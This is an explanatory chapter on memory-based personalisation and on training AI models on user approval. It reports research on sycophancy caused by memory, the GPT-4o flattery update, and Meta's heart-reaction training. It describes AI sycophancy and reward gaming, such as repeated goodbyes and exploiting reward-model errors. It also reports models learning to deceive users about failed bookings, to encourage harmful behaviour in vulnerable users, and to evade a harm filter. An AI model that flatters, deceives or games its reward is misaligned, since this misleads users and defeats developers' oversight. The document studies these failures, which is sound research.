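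An assistant can give old corrections less weight over time. In the earlier shrinkage example, sixteen corrections moved the assistant's target for formality from the typical user's 5 to 8.2. If each correction counts half as much after six months, the sixteen count as four after a year without new ones, and the target falls to 7. This helps a user whose taste has changed, but it forces a user with stable tastes to repeat old corrections. A preference for British spelling should therefore fade much more slowly than a preference about the tone of a particular negotiation.

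Decay works only if the assistant's own output can't renew the preference. If every unedited formal email counts as new evidence that the user prefers formality, the old corrections never fade. New explicit corrections should renew a preference, and so should text the user wrote without the assistant's draft, since the assistant hasn't shaped its style. Decay also returns the assistant to the typical user's style, so it can free a user from old habits, but making the writing less conventional still requires exploration.

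## Mirroring and misapplied preferences in assistants with memory

An assistant with memory usually stores notes about a user that are much shorter than the conversations they came from, so the notes can easily leave out the details that show where a correction applies.

### From a conversation to a note in the prompt

Most memory systems work in three steps. A language model extracts short notes from a conversation. When the user writes again, software retrieves the notes that seem relevant. It then inserts them into the prompt, often as a list above the user's message, and the assistant answers based on both. A correction meant for one case can become a general rule at any of these steps.

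Extraction can drop the scope of a correction. When the user changes "Hey" to "Dear" in a client email, the system might store "Prefers formal greetings" and omit that this was for a client. Extraction can also drop one side of a disagreement. If the user insists that the meeting is on 13 March and the assistant points to an invitation for 12 March, a system that takes notes only from the user's messages will store the wrong date without the objection.

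Retrieval can bring up a note in the wrong situation. The software typically converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It then picks the notes whose embeddings are closest to that of the new message. This similarity suggests that a note and a message concern the same subject, but not that the preference in the note applies. For example, a birthday message to the user's brother needs a greeting, so the search may well return the note about formal greetings.

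Once the note is in the prompt, the assistant can't tell whether it is based on one edit or fifty. The prompt may also include an instruction to personalise the answer, which makes the assistant more likely to treat the note as a rule.

One safeguard is to require more evidence before storing a preference. HypReflect attaches confidence scores to its hypotheses about a user. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses fixed thresholds to build a benchmark's profiles of 200 users from over a million anonymised social-media actions. An explicit action that supports a preference, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching most of a video, counts for half. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, but a short-term interest needs only 3. Scrolling past a post doesn't count unless the user skips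 many similar posts.

These thresholds suit social media, where the users averaged more than 4,000 actions in 30 days. An assistant that followed them would make the user correct the greeting 20 times. Recording the context of each edit, as DoubleAgents does, is probably more practical.

### More agreement from an assistant that knows the user

Memory can affect answers even when the stored notes are accurate and have little to do with the question. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 US college students. Each student talked to GPT 4.1 Mini in one continuous conversation, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then compared several models' answers with and without these conversations as context.

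To measure agreement, the researchers took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. In all ten, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They used ChatGPT to rewrite the posts as situations any student might face, each ending with a version of "Was I wrong?" They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

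Five models answered with no context, with a participant's full conversation, and with a memory profile that a language model had extracted from the conversation. The table shows the percentage of answers that were sycophantic without context and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
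| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

The changes are regression estimates for participants who were neither men nor liberals, but Jain and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or politics.

In the first three models, the profiles had a much larger effect than the full conversations, although they contained less information. One likely reason is that the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the profiles from that of the instruction.

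Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers added a string of unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, with no personal details, the rate of sycophantic answers rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. How well a model understood a participant's personality made no significant difference. It therefore seems more likely that the models became more agreeable in general when the prompt was long or asked for personalisation than that they learned that particular users wanted approval.

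In a test of viewpoint mirroring, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible US government policy on a topic such as immigration or taxes, once with the participant's conversation as context and once without. Participants read the two versions in random order and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their political views. On average, including the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings.

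The match was closer when the model could infer the participant's politics. Participants rated the model's guess about their views from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model made no guess. Each additional point was associated with a rise in the match of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess was therefore associated with a rise of about 0.4 for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini on the four-point scale, compared with no guess. Participants supplied both ratings, so part of this link could come from people who rate generously in general. The researchers tested viewpoint mirroring only with full conversations, so the result may not hold for memory profiles.

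The study used a small, narrow sample of 38 students and ten conflicts. The researchers built the memory profiles with a simple method, and commercial systems may build theirs differently. Llama's results are less reliable than the other models' because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of participants' conversations that made the model produce nonsense. The original Reddit verdicts may also fit the rewritten situations less well because the rewriting removed many details.

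GPT-4o judged which answers were sycophantic, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300. Random errors by GPT-4o would make the measured differences smaller. If GPT-4o made more errors on personalised answers, the results could be too high or too low.

### Misconceptions that outlast the conversation

A memory system can also store a user's mistake and bring it back later. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MIST to measure how often this changes the assistant's answer. It uses 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each, one language model played a user with a plausible misconception and another played the assistant.

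The researchers then asked a model the original question with no context, with the whole earlier chat, or with notes from one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep). To measure sycophancy, they took the questions the model answered correctly without context and counted how many it answered with the user's wrong option when given the chat or notes. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, in percent.

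| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole earlier chat | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |

On the moral dilemmas, notes from Mem0 reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 94.8% to 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%. All five models in the study showed at least a threefold increase in sycophancy on these dilemmas with at least one of the memory systems. GPT 5.1's stable results in the study by Jain and colleagues therefore don't mean that newer models are immune.

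An assistant might reasonably take a user's own values into account on moral questions. But the source of these dilemmas had excluded controversial norms, so adopting the user's view here usually meant endorsing conduct that most people would consider wrong.

Bensal and colleagues tested the parts of the system in different combinations and traced the problem mainly to extraction. With a minimal prompt, replacing the whole chat with extracted notes raised sycophancy on the moral dilemmas from 12.6% to 27.7%. Insertion also contributed. Presenting the whole chat in the prompt normally used for memories raised the rate from 12.6% to 21.4%.

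The notes often omit the assistant's objections. When the assistant challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which appears to store some of the assistant's replies. With Mem0, it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user accepted the criticism, however, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, so Mem0 can evidently record a change of mind when the user expresses it.

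Ignoring everything the user believes would be a poor solution. When the simulated user was right, notes from the memory systems led models to correct 38% to 43% of the science answers they had initially got wrong.

The researchers tried three remedies with Mem0. The first added a warning to the prompt that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions. The second labelled every message as the user's, so that Mem0 would also take notes from the assistant's replies. The third replaced the notes with a prose summary of roughly the same length that recorded who had said what. To check whether the system still remembered useful details, they used a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations.

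| Remedy | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Warning in the prompt | 2.4 | 26.5 | 72.6 |
| Notes from the assistant's replies | 2.2 | 20.3 | 75.2 |
| Summary | 1.3 | 12.8 | 75.7 |

The summaries worked best, with no loss of recall. For the client meeting, a summary could record that the user gave 13 March but the invitation listed 12 March. But the summaries in this test had no way to reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would probably accumulate over a long history. Relabelling the messages has a more immediate flaw, because Mem0 often attributed the assistant's correction to the user and stored the two positions as one conflicting belief. Bensal and colleagues regard relabelling as a way to test their explanation rather than a finished product.

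The conversations were synthetic. Human raters found most of them at least partly realistic, including 76% of a sample of the moral conversations, but real users may argue less neatly or change the subject.

### Personal history in factual answers

A user's history can distort an assistant's answer even when the user has never expressed a view on the question. For example, a user who often discusses one film director might ask who made an unrelated film, and the assistant might name that director. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) use the term personalisation-induced hallucinations for mistakes that the model makes with the user's history but would not make without it.

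The PFQABench benchmark has 1,000 questions for 500 users with long chat histories. Half the questions require the history, and the other half are about public facts, where the history shouldn't change the answer. Researchers tested three models with 7 to 14 billion weights and four ways of adding personal information. Depending on the combination, the models answered only 8.8% to 40.4% of the factual questions correctly. The benchmark was designed to expose this failure, so these figures don't show how often it happens in everyday use. Accuracy fell as the researchers included more of the history.

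To correct the problem, Sun and colleagues adjust the model's hidden state while it answers. They first find the layer where the user's history most affects the probability of the right answer. At that layer, a small classifier estimates p, the probability that the history is interfering with the facts. Let h be the hidden state with the history, and v the difference between h and the hidden state without the history. The hard version of the method removes that difference whenever p reaches a threshold τ:

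h' = h − v if p ≥ τ; otherwise h' = h

The soft version makes a gradual adjustment instead:

h' = h + γ(p − 0.5)s

The direction s is the average hidden state for factual questions that the model answers correctly without the history, minus the average for personal questions that it can answer only with the history. γ sets the strength of the adjustment, which moves the model towards its factual behaviour if p is above 0.5 and towards its personalised behaviour if p is below 0.5. A mixed version uses the soft adjustment below the threshold and removes the whole difference above it.

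The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with a method that adds a profile of the user to the prompt, in percent.

| Version | Factual questions right | Personal questions right |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.2 | 47.2 |
| Hard | 80.8 | 37.6 |
| Soft | 20.8 | 48.4 |
| Mixed | 75.2 | 46.4 |

Nearly all of the factual improvement comes from removing the history's effect, so it depends on the classifier recognising when to do this. That may be easier in PFQABench than in real use. The factual questions come from general-knowledge datasets and the personal ones from tests of chat memory, so the classifier may mostly be learning to tell the two kinds of question apart. But a user who asks which painkiller is safe with their allergy needs an answer that uses both medical facts and personal history.

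Sun and colleagues also simulated what happens when people learn from a personalised assistant. Small language models played students and asked larger models about facts the students didn't know. The students' final accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teacher had the personal history, and mixed steering recovered much of the loss. Human students might be more or less easily misled than these models.

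### Preferences used where they don't belong

A factually correct answer can still misuse what the assistant knows about the user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides over-personalisation into three kinds: bringing up irrelevant personal details, agreeing too readily with the user, and repeating the same details in answer to different questions. The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users. For example, one user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of transferring web pages, and an answer that mentions recipes would count as misuse.

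The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Simple retrieval means searching past conversations directly, without a separate system for writing and organising notes.

| Test | No memory | Simple retrieval | Mem0 | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question unrelated to the user | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 42.7 |
| Question only superficially related | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
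| Varied answers to related questions | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.7 |
| Resisting a false factual claim | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 39.2 |
| Not taking the user's side automatically | 83.4 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| Rejecting an invented memory | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 23.4 |

Across all the models and memory systems, adding memory reduced the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. A model without memory has an unfair advantage on the first two tests, because it has no personal details to bring up. But this advantage doesn't explain why memory also made models more willing to accept false claims.

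Better recall doesn't prevent an assistant from misusing what it remembers. MemOS answered 77.9% of the LoCoMo recall questions correctly, compared with 48.7% for simple retrieval, yet it scored lower than simple retrieval overall on OP-Bench. Mem0 answered only 6.1% of the same recall questions correctly and still produced plenty of irrelevant personalisation. The effect of memory systems may vary more than these results suggest. Jiang and colleagues found that they increased over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others. Jiang and colleagues also count lecturing the user and revealing sensitive guesses about them, two problems that OP-Bench doesn't test separately.

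Hu and colleagues looked for causes in both retrieval and attention. The memory systems returned many notes for unrelated questions, although most had little similarity to the question. A similarity cutoff could discard those notes, but it wouldn't work for superficially related questions, for which the notes retrieved by a system called MemU had an average similarity of around 80%.

The models also gave retrieved notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after adjusting for length. This is consistent with notes crowding out the question but doesn't prove it, because attention measures where the model draws information from, not how that information changes the answer. An experiment that reduced attention to the notes would give stronger evidence.

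*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise when a preference applies. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, and the assistant should ignore the preference. In other cases, it should let the preference determine the answer, or offer suggestions that fit the preference alongside general ones. In RPEval, the paper's benchmark, models must choose among these three options.

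People correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so 6% of the time, GPT-5 12%, GPT-4.1 28% and DeepSeek-V3 38%, although the prompt explicitly told the models to judge whether the preference applied. When several preferences appeared together, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, and no model exceeded 6%. Models rarely left out a useful preference in their written answers.

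Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The ranking of the three larger models fits that claim, but the smallest model scored lowest. A better-supported explanation is that models tend to reuse words already in the prompt. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant preferences in the prompt made words such as "lively" and "reunion" more probable, and the answer drifted towards a party.

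Both benchmarks rely heavily on questions and preferences written by language models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead had 87 people judge answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. They built memory profiles from their own accounts and recent experiences. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with nine retrieved notes and one without notes. The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged using memory. The table shows how often people preferred each answer, in percent.

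| Instruction | With memory | Without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use where relevant | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

Whether people preferred answers that used memory depended as much on the model as on the instruction. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2 were told to use memory where relevant, people preferred their answers with memory more often than those without. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, people preferred the answer without memory 59.5% of the time and the one with memory 30.7%. The researchers selected questions where memory had substantially changed the answer, so memory may make little difference to many everyday requests. When it does make a difference, people seem about as likely to dislike the result as to like it.

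### What the guards cost

The simplest safeguard is to check whether retrieved notes are relevant before using them. Hu and colleagues tested three prompts that ask the model to do this and two methods that condense the notes. The more effective methods improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but often reduced LoCoMo scores, by up to 8.5%. The methods that preserved recall improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. A strict check removes some notes the user would have wanted the assistant to use. None of the methods reduced misuse to the level of a model without memory.

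A reminder in the prompt can make the problem worse. Feng and colleagues tested one on failure cases from a commercial assistant. The model handled every preference correctly in 48.2% of cases without a guard, but in only 12.6% with the reminder. When asked to reason step by step, it did so in 34.2%.

With their own method, RP-Reasoner, the model considers a more specific question, whether a user who wanted this preference applied would have phrased the request this way. The method loosely follows Bayes' rule. For example, if the system has stored "Prefers formal greetings" and the user asks for a birthday message to their brother, the model considers three possible intentions and ranks them in two ways, with 1 as the best.

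| What the user might want | Fit with the wording of the request | Plausibility given the stored preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An informal message | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A formal message | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A choice of both | 2 | 3 | 5 |

These illustrative ranks favour the informal message, since a user who wanted a formal one would probably have asked for it. The method chooses the lowest total and breaks ties at random. Ranks remove the need for exact probabilities, but they don't show how much better one explanation is than another.

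RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73.4% of the commercial failure cases. On RPEval's harder cases with several preferences, the rate rose from 1.3% to only 24.0%. The average severity of errors fell from 3.5 to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The method sometimes left out preferences it should have used, though Feng and colleagues describe this loss as small. Considering several intentions also takes more computation than answering directly.

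Steering reduced measured personalisation less. Across all models and methods in PFQABench, the mixed version lowered accuracy on personal questions by at most 3.6 percentage points, while the hard version lowered it by 1.2 to 10 points. But steering requires access to the model's internal states, so a company that uses another developer's model through an ordinary interface can't apply it. Steering also targets interference with factual answers, but doesn't address the misuse of a valid preference, such as applying a preference for formal writing to a birthday message.

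These guards all act after the system has stored its notes. Extracting better notes may avoid part of the trade-off, since the summaries in MIST reduced sycophancy without reducing recall. Better notes wouldn't solve the whole problem, because an accurate and complete note can still be irrelevant to the next request.

A fourth approach is to use human judgments to learn when memory improves an answer. Existing automatic judges are poor guides to this because they favor memory more often than people do. In 291 comparisons where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge chose it 67.2% of the time, and a standard reward model that could see the notes chose it 81.1% of the time. An assistant trained on either model's scores would learn to bring up personal details more often than its users want.

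*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trains a replacement on people's own judgements. A language model first reads examples of their choices and proposes criteria that might explain them. These become 12 features, such as whether the notes are relevant to the question and whether an answer assumes too much about the user. For each pair, the method measures the difference between the two answers on every feature, x, and estimates the probability that the person prefers the one with memory:

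P(prefers memory) = σ(b + w · x)

The regression learns the weights w and the constant b from the judgements. It correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences for people whose judgements weren't in its training data. The GPT-5.2 judge reached 58.1%, and always choosing the answer without memory would have reached 55.0%. There may be little room for improvement on this data, because when ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in only 73.9% of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference.

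The two largest weights were for headings and length rather than memory use. People were more likely to prefer the answer with memory when it had more headings or was longer than the other one. An assistant trained on this reward could learn to write longer answers with more headings as well as to use memory more carefully. The researchers have so far used the reward only to predict choices and have not measured how much useful personalisation it might remove.

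## Training on user approval

Some developers predict what users will like and also train the assistant on those predictions. They often use approval signals such as thumbs-up or heart reactions.

### The feedback loop

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can hold a finger on a reply and add a heart, known as a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how Meta trained a model on these hearts. They took a million examples from real conversations and labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They then trained a reward model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.

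The next stage trained the assistant, or policy, to write replies with higher predicted scores. For each request, the policy wrote four replies, software picked the one with the highest score, and training made the policy more likely to write similar replies. Once a developer releases the new policy, users' reactions to its replies can train the next reward model.

This loop can correct some of its mistakes. If users dislike the new replies and don't give them hearts, the next reward model will score such replies lower. But the loop can't correct a fault that users don't notice before they rate the reply. A user may give a heart to a cheerful email that confirms the meeting for the wrong day, and discover the mistake only when the client doesn't turn up.

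### How a small flaw grows

Suppose training can change only how flattering the replies are. Let w be a reply's flattery relative to the starting model's average, measured in standard deviations. The reward model scores the reply at 0.5w, but its real value to the user is 0.5w − 0.1w², because a little flattery is pleasant but too much is misleading. The two formulas nearly agree when w is close to zero, so reactions to the starting model's replies would barely reveal the reward model's error.

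If flattery in the starting model's replies follows a bell curve, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β raises average flattery by 0.5/β. The table shows the effect of weakening the penalty.

| KL penalty, β | Increase in average flattery | Predicted gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 5 | −5 |

The predicted gain keeps rising after the real gain has started to fall, a problem called reward over-optimisation. Repeating the loop can have the same effect as weakening the penalty. If each new policy becomes the reference for the next, ten rounds with β = 0.5 also raise average flattery by 10, unless new reactions correct the reward model.

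### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

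OpenAI published two explanations within a week of the rollback. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

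OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It published no reward weights or measurements of sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data mattered.

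OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. Such changes can still cause trouble together. Suppose a frank reply earns 1 point more total reward than an agreeable one, and each of two changes reduces that lead by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the frank reply 0.4 points ahead, but both together put it 0.2 points behind, and training starts to favour the agreeable reply.

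The checks before release gave mixed results. The model generally did well in offline tests, which run it on prepared requests. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the behaviour of a small number of users who tried the new model with that of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

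The A/B test was a poor check on this update. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and the training had rewarded the model for replies likely to receive a thumbs-up. Flattery that earned thumbs-ups could therefore improve the model's results in both training and testing.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early and publish the known limitations of each update. The first account also describes a plan to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training, but neither account reports the results of these plans.

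Removing the thumbs signal would probably not eliminate sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of their training. After training on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose more in the final stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%, although that stage rewarded answers that software could check.

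The evidence on where in training sycophancy begins is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier finding of sycophancy in models trained only to predict text did not replicate on OpenAI's models of that type. The study by Yang and colleagues didn't test a feedback loop of live user reactions, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update.

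### Training for hearts

The Meta AI study reports numbers that OpenAI's accounts lack. Han and colleagues first checked whether their reward model could predict how users would react to a new version of the assistant. They used it to score ten versions on the same 10,000 requests, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when real users tried each version.

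None of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation shows that the score is a good guide to ordinary changes in a model, but not that it stays reliable once a model is trained to raise it. The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. In a live test, each version answered at least a million requests.

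| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so an increase of 28% means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The gain of 9.7% was only just statistically significant. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural zero, so its fall of 16% doesn't mean the replies were 16% less useful. The fall does show that the two goals conflicted more as the weight on hearts increased.

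The extra goodbyes are a clear case of over-optimisation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often use hearts to close a conversation, so the policy learned to produce farewells. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish or just "ok". Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version with no weight on hearts.

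The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. A release test based on hearts alone would have picked the version that said goodbye most often. Han and colleagues recommend using the score in release decisions only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety, because used alone it would mainly reward a positive tone.

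### Four biases in users' reactions

A second Meta project gives user reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. The researchers also trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases that make these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward.

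Delayed feedback makes useful questions look worse than they are. If an assistant asks "Which client do you mean?" before drafting an email, the user will probably give a thumbs-up only to the finished draft. The reward model then learns to score a long answer above a clarifying question, even when the answer is a guess.

Ending bias occurs when users react at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The reward model attributes to these phrases approval that the user may have meant for the whole conversation. Nie and colleagues link this bias to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, and it also explains the goodbyes in Meta AI.

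The balance of positive and negative reactions also varies between uses, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict reactions fairly accurately just by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what makes one reply better than another. In principle, a policy trained on its scores could score higher by steering users towards the kinds of conversation that get more approval.

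The last bias comes from the earlier conversation. A user who is already delighted may give a thumbs-up to whatever comes next, while a frustrated user may ignore an excellent reply. The reward model then gives too much weight to the user's earlier mood and too little to the latest reply.

Because of these biases, Nie and colleagues use the predictions only as additional scores for ranking replies. Existing models write several replies to a request, the scores help pick the best one, and the next model trains on it as an example. The predictions can therefore favour only replies that an existing model has already written. Ranking isn't safe in itself, since Meta AI's training also picked the best of four replies. Unlike Nie and colleagues' method, it did so with the newest policy for roughly 10,000 steps.

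Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. After the public launch, seven of eight versions increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged. Most of the training signal came from annotators, and new features such as image generation also contributed to the gains, so these results don't show how much the user signals helped. More engagement also doesn't prove that users were better off.

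Version 12 was the exception. In the live test, regular use hardly changed and the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. Yet on conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, this win rate was 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now treat an unusually high win rate, or a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of conversations, as a warning.

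Correcting the reward model may not be enough to stop a habit from spreading. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from replies before scoring, so the reward model couldn't favour replies that used them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the rise to the policy copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations.

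### Simulated users who reward harm

Models trained on user approval can learn worse habits than cheerful goodbyes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four simulated settings. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of training, the model held new conversations and was trained on the new ratings, as in a live feedback loop.

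| Setting | What earned positive feedback | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking travel | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
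| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of these settings. It began behaving harmfully within a few rounds, and larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to do so.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then split the users into a majority who rewarded appropriate advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the policy learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others suitable advice. These descriptions initially suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect remained when the researchers removed that hint.

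Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. The first added examples from safety datasets to the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

The second attempt used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy instead learned to discourage users from booking, a subtler behaviour that the filter often missed. In the therapy and political settings, it removed much of the obvious harm, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour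 from the borderline conversations that remained.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward harm. Their experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but they do not measure how many exist or how often a real product would harm them. The booking setting depends less on the assumption that such users exist, because even a sensible user may thank an assistant for a booking if the error is hidden. The conversations were only one or two turns long, so they provide little evidence about manipulation over weeks.

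*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports a related result, though it is not a direct replication. When 10% of the simulated users were biased, one model's deception rate rose from 26.9% to 30.5% after training. When 50% were biased, it reached 33.5%. The effect was much milder than in the earlier study, but it also came from simulated users.

### Reducing the influence of approval

Combining approval with other rewards helps only if those rewards don't share its flaws. Trained annotators are less likely than users to reward a farewell, but they can still overlook a wrong date in a confident email. Checking the date against a calendar avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the email.

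How a developer combines the rewards also matters. Han and colleagues used separate sets of requests for hearts, helpfulness and safety, so a needless goodbye on a request from the hearts set drew no direct penalty for being unhelpful. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. For the client email, a friendly tone would then earn no reward unless the email was also useful.

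A delayed measure, such as whether users return, can reveal some faults that immediate reactions miss, since people may return less often to an assistant that gave them bad advice. But they may also return to one that flatters them. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, using Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Software chose among four candidate replies at each turn of a simulated conversation, and a separate model predicted whether the user would return.

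Choosing replies likely to make the user voice agreement raised the predicted return rate by 1.47 percentage points compared with choosing at random. Using a combination of 26 signals, including signs of insight and distress, raised it by 1.54 points, while targeting return visits directly raised it by only 0.78. Rewarding agreement also led simulated users to write shorter messages and mention less distress, which the researchers interpret as users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A developer who looked only at return visits would see little difference between rewarding agreement and rewarding the combined signals.

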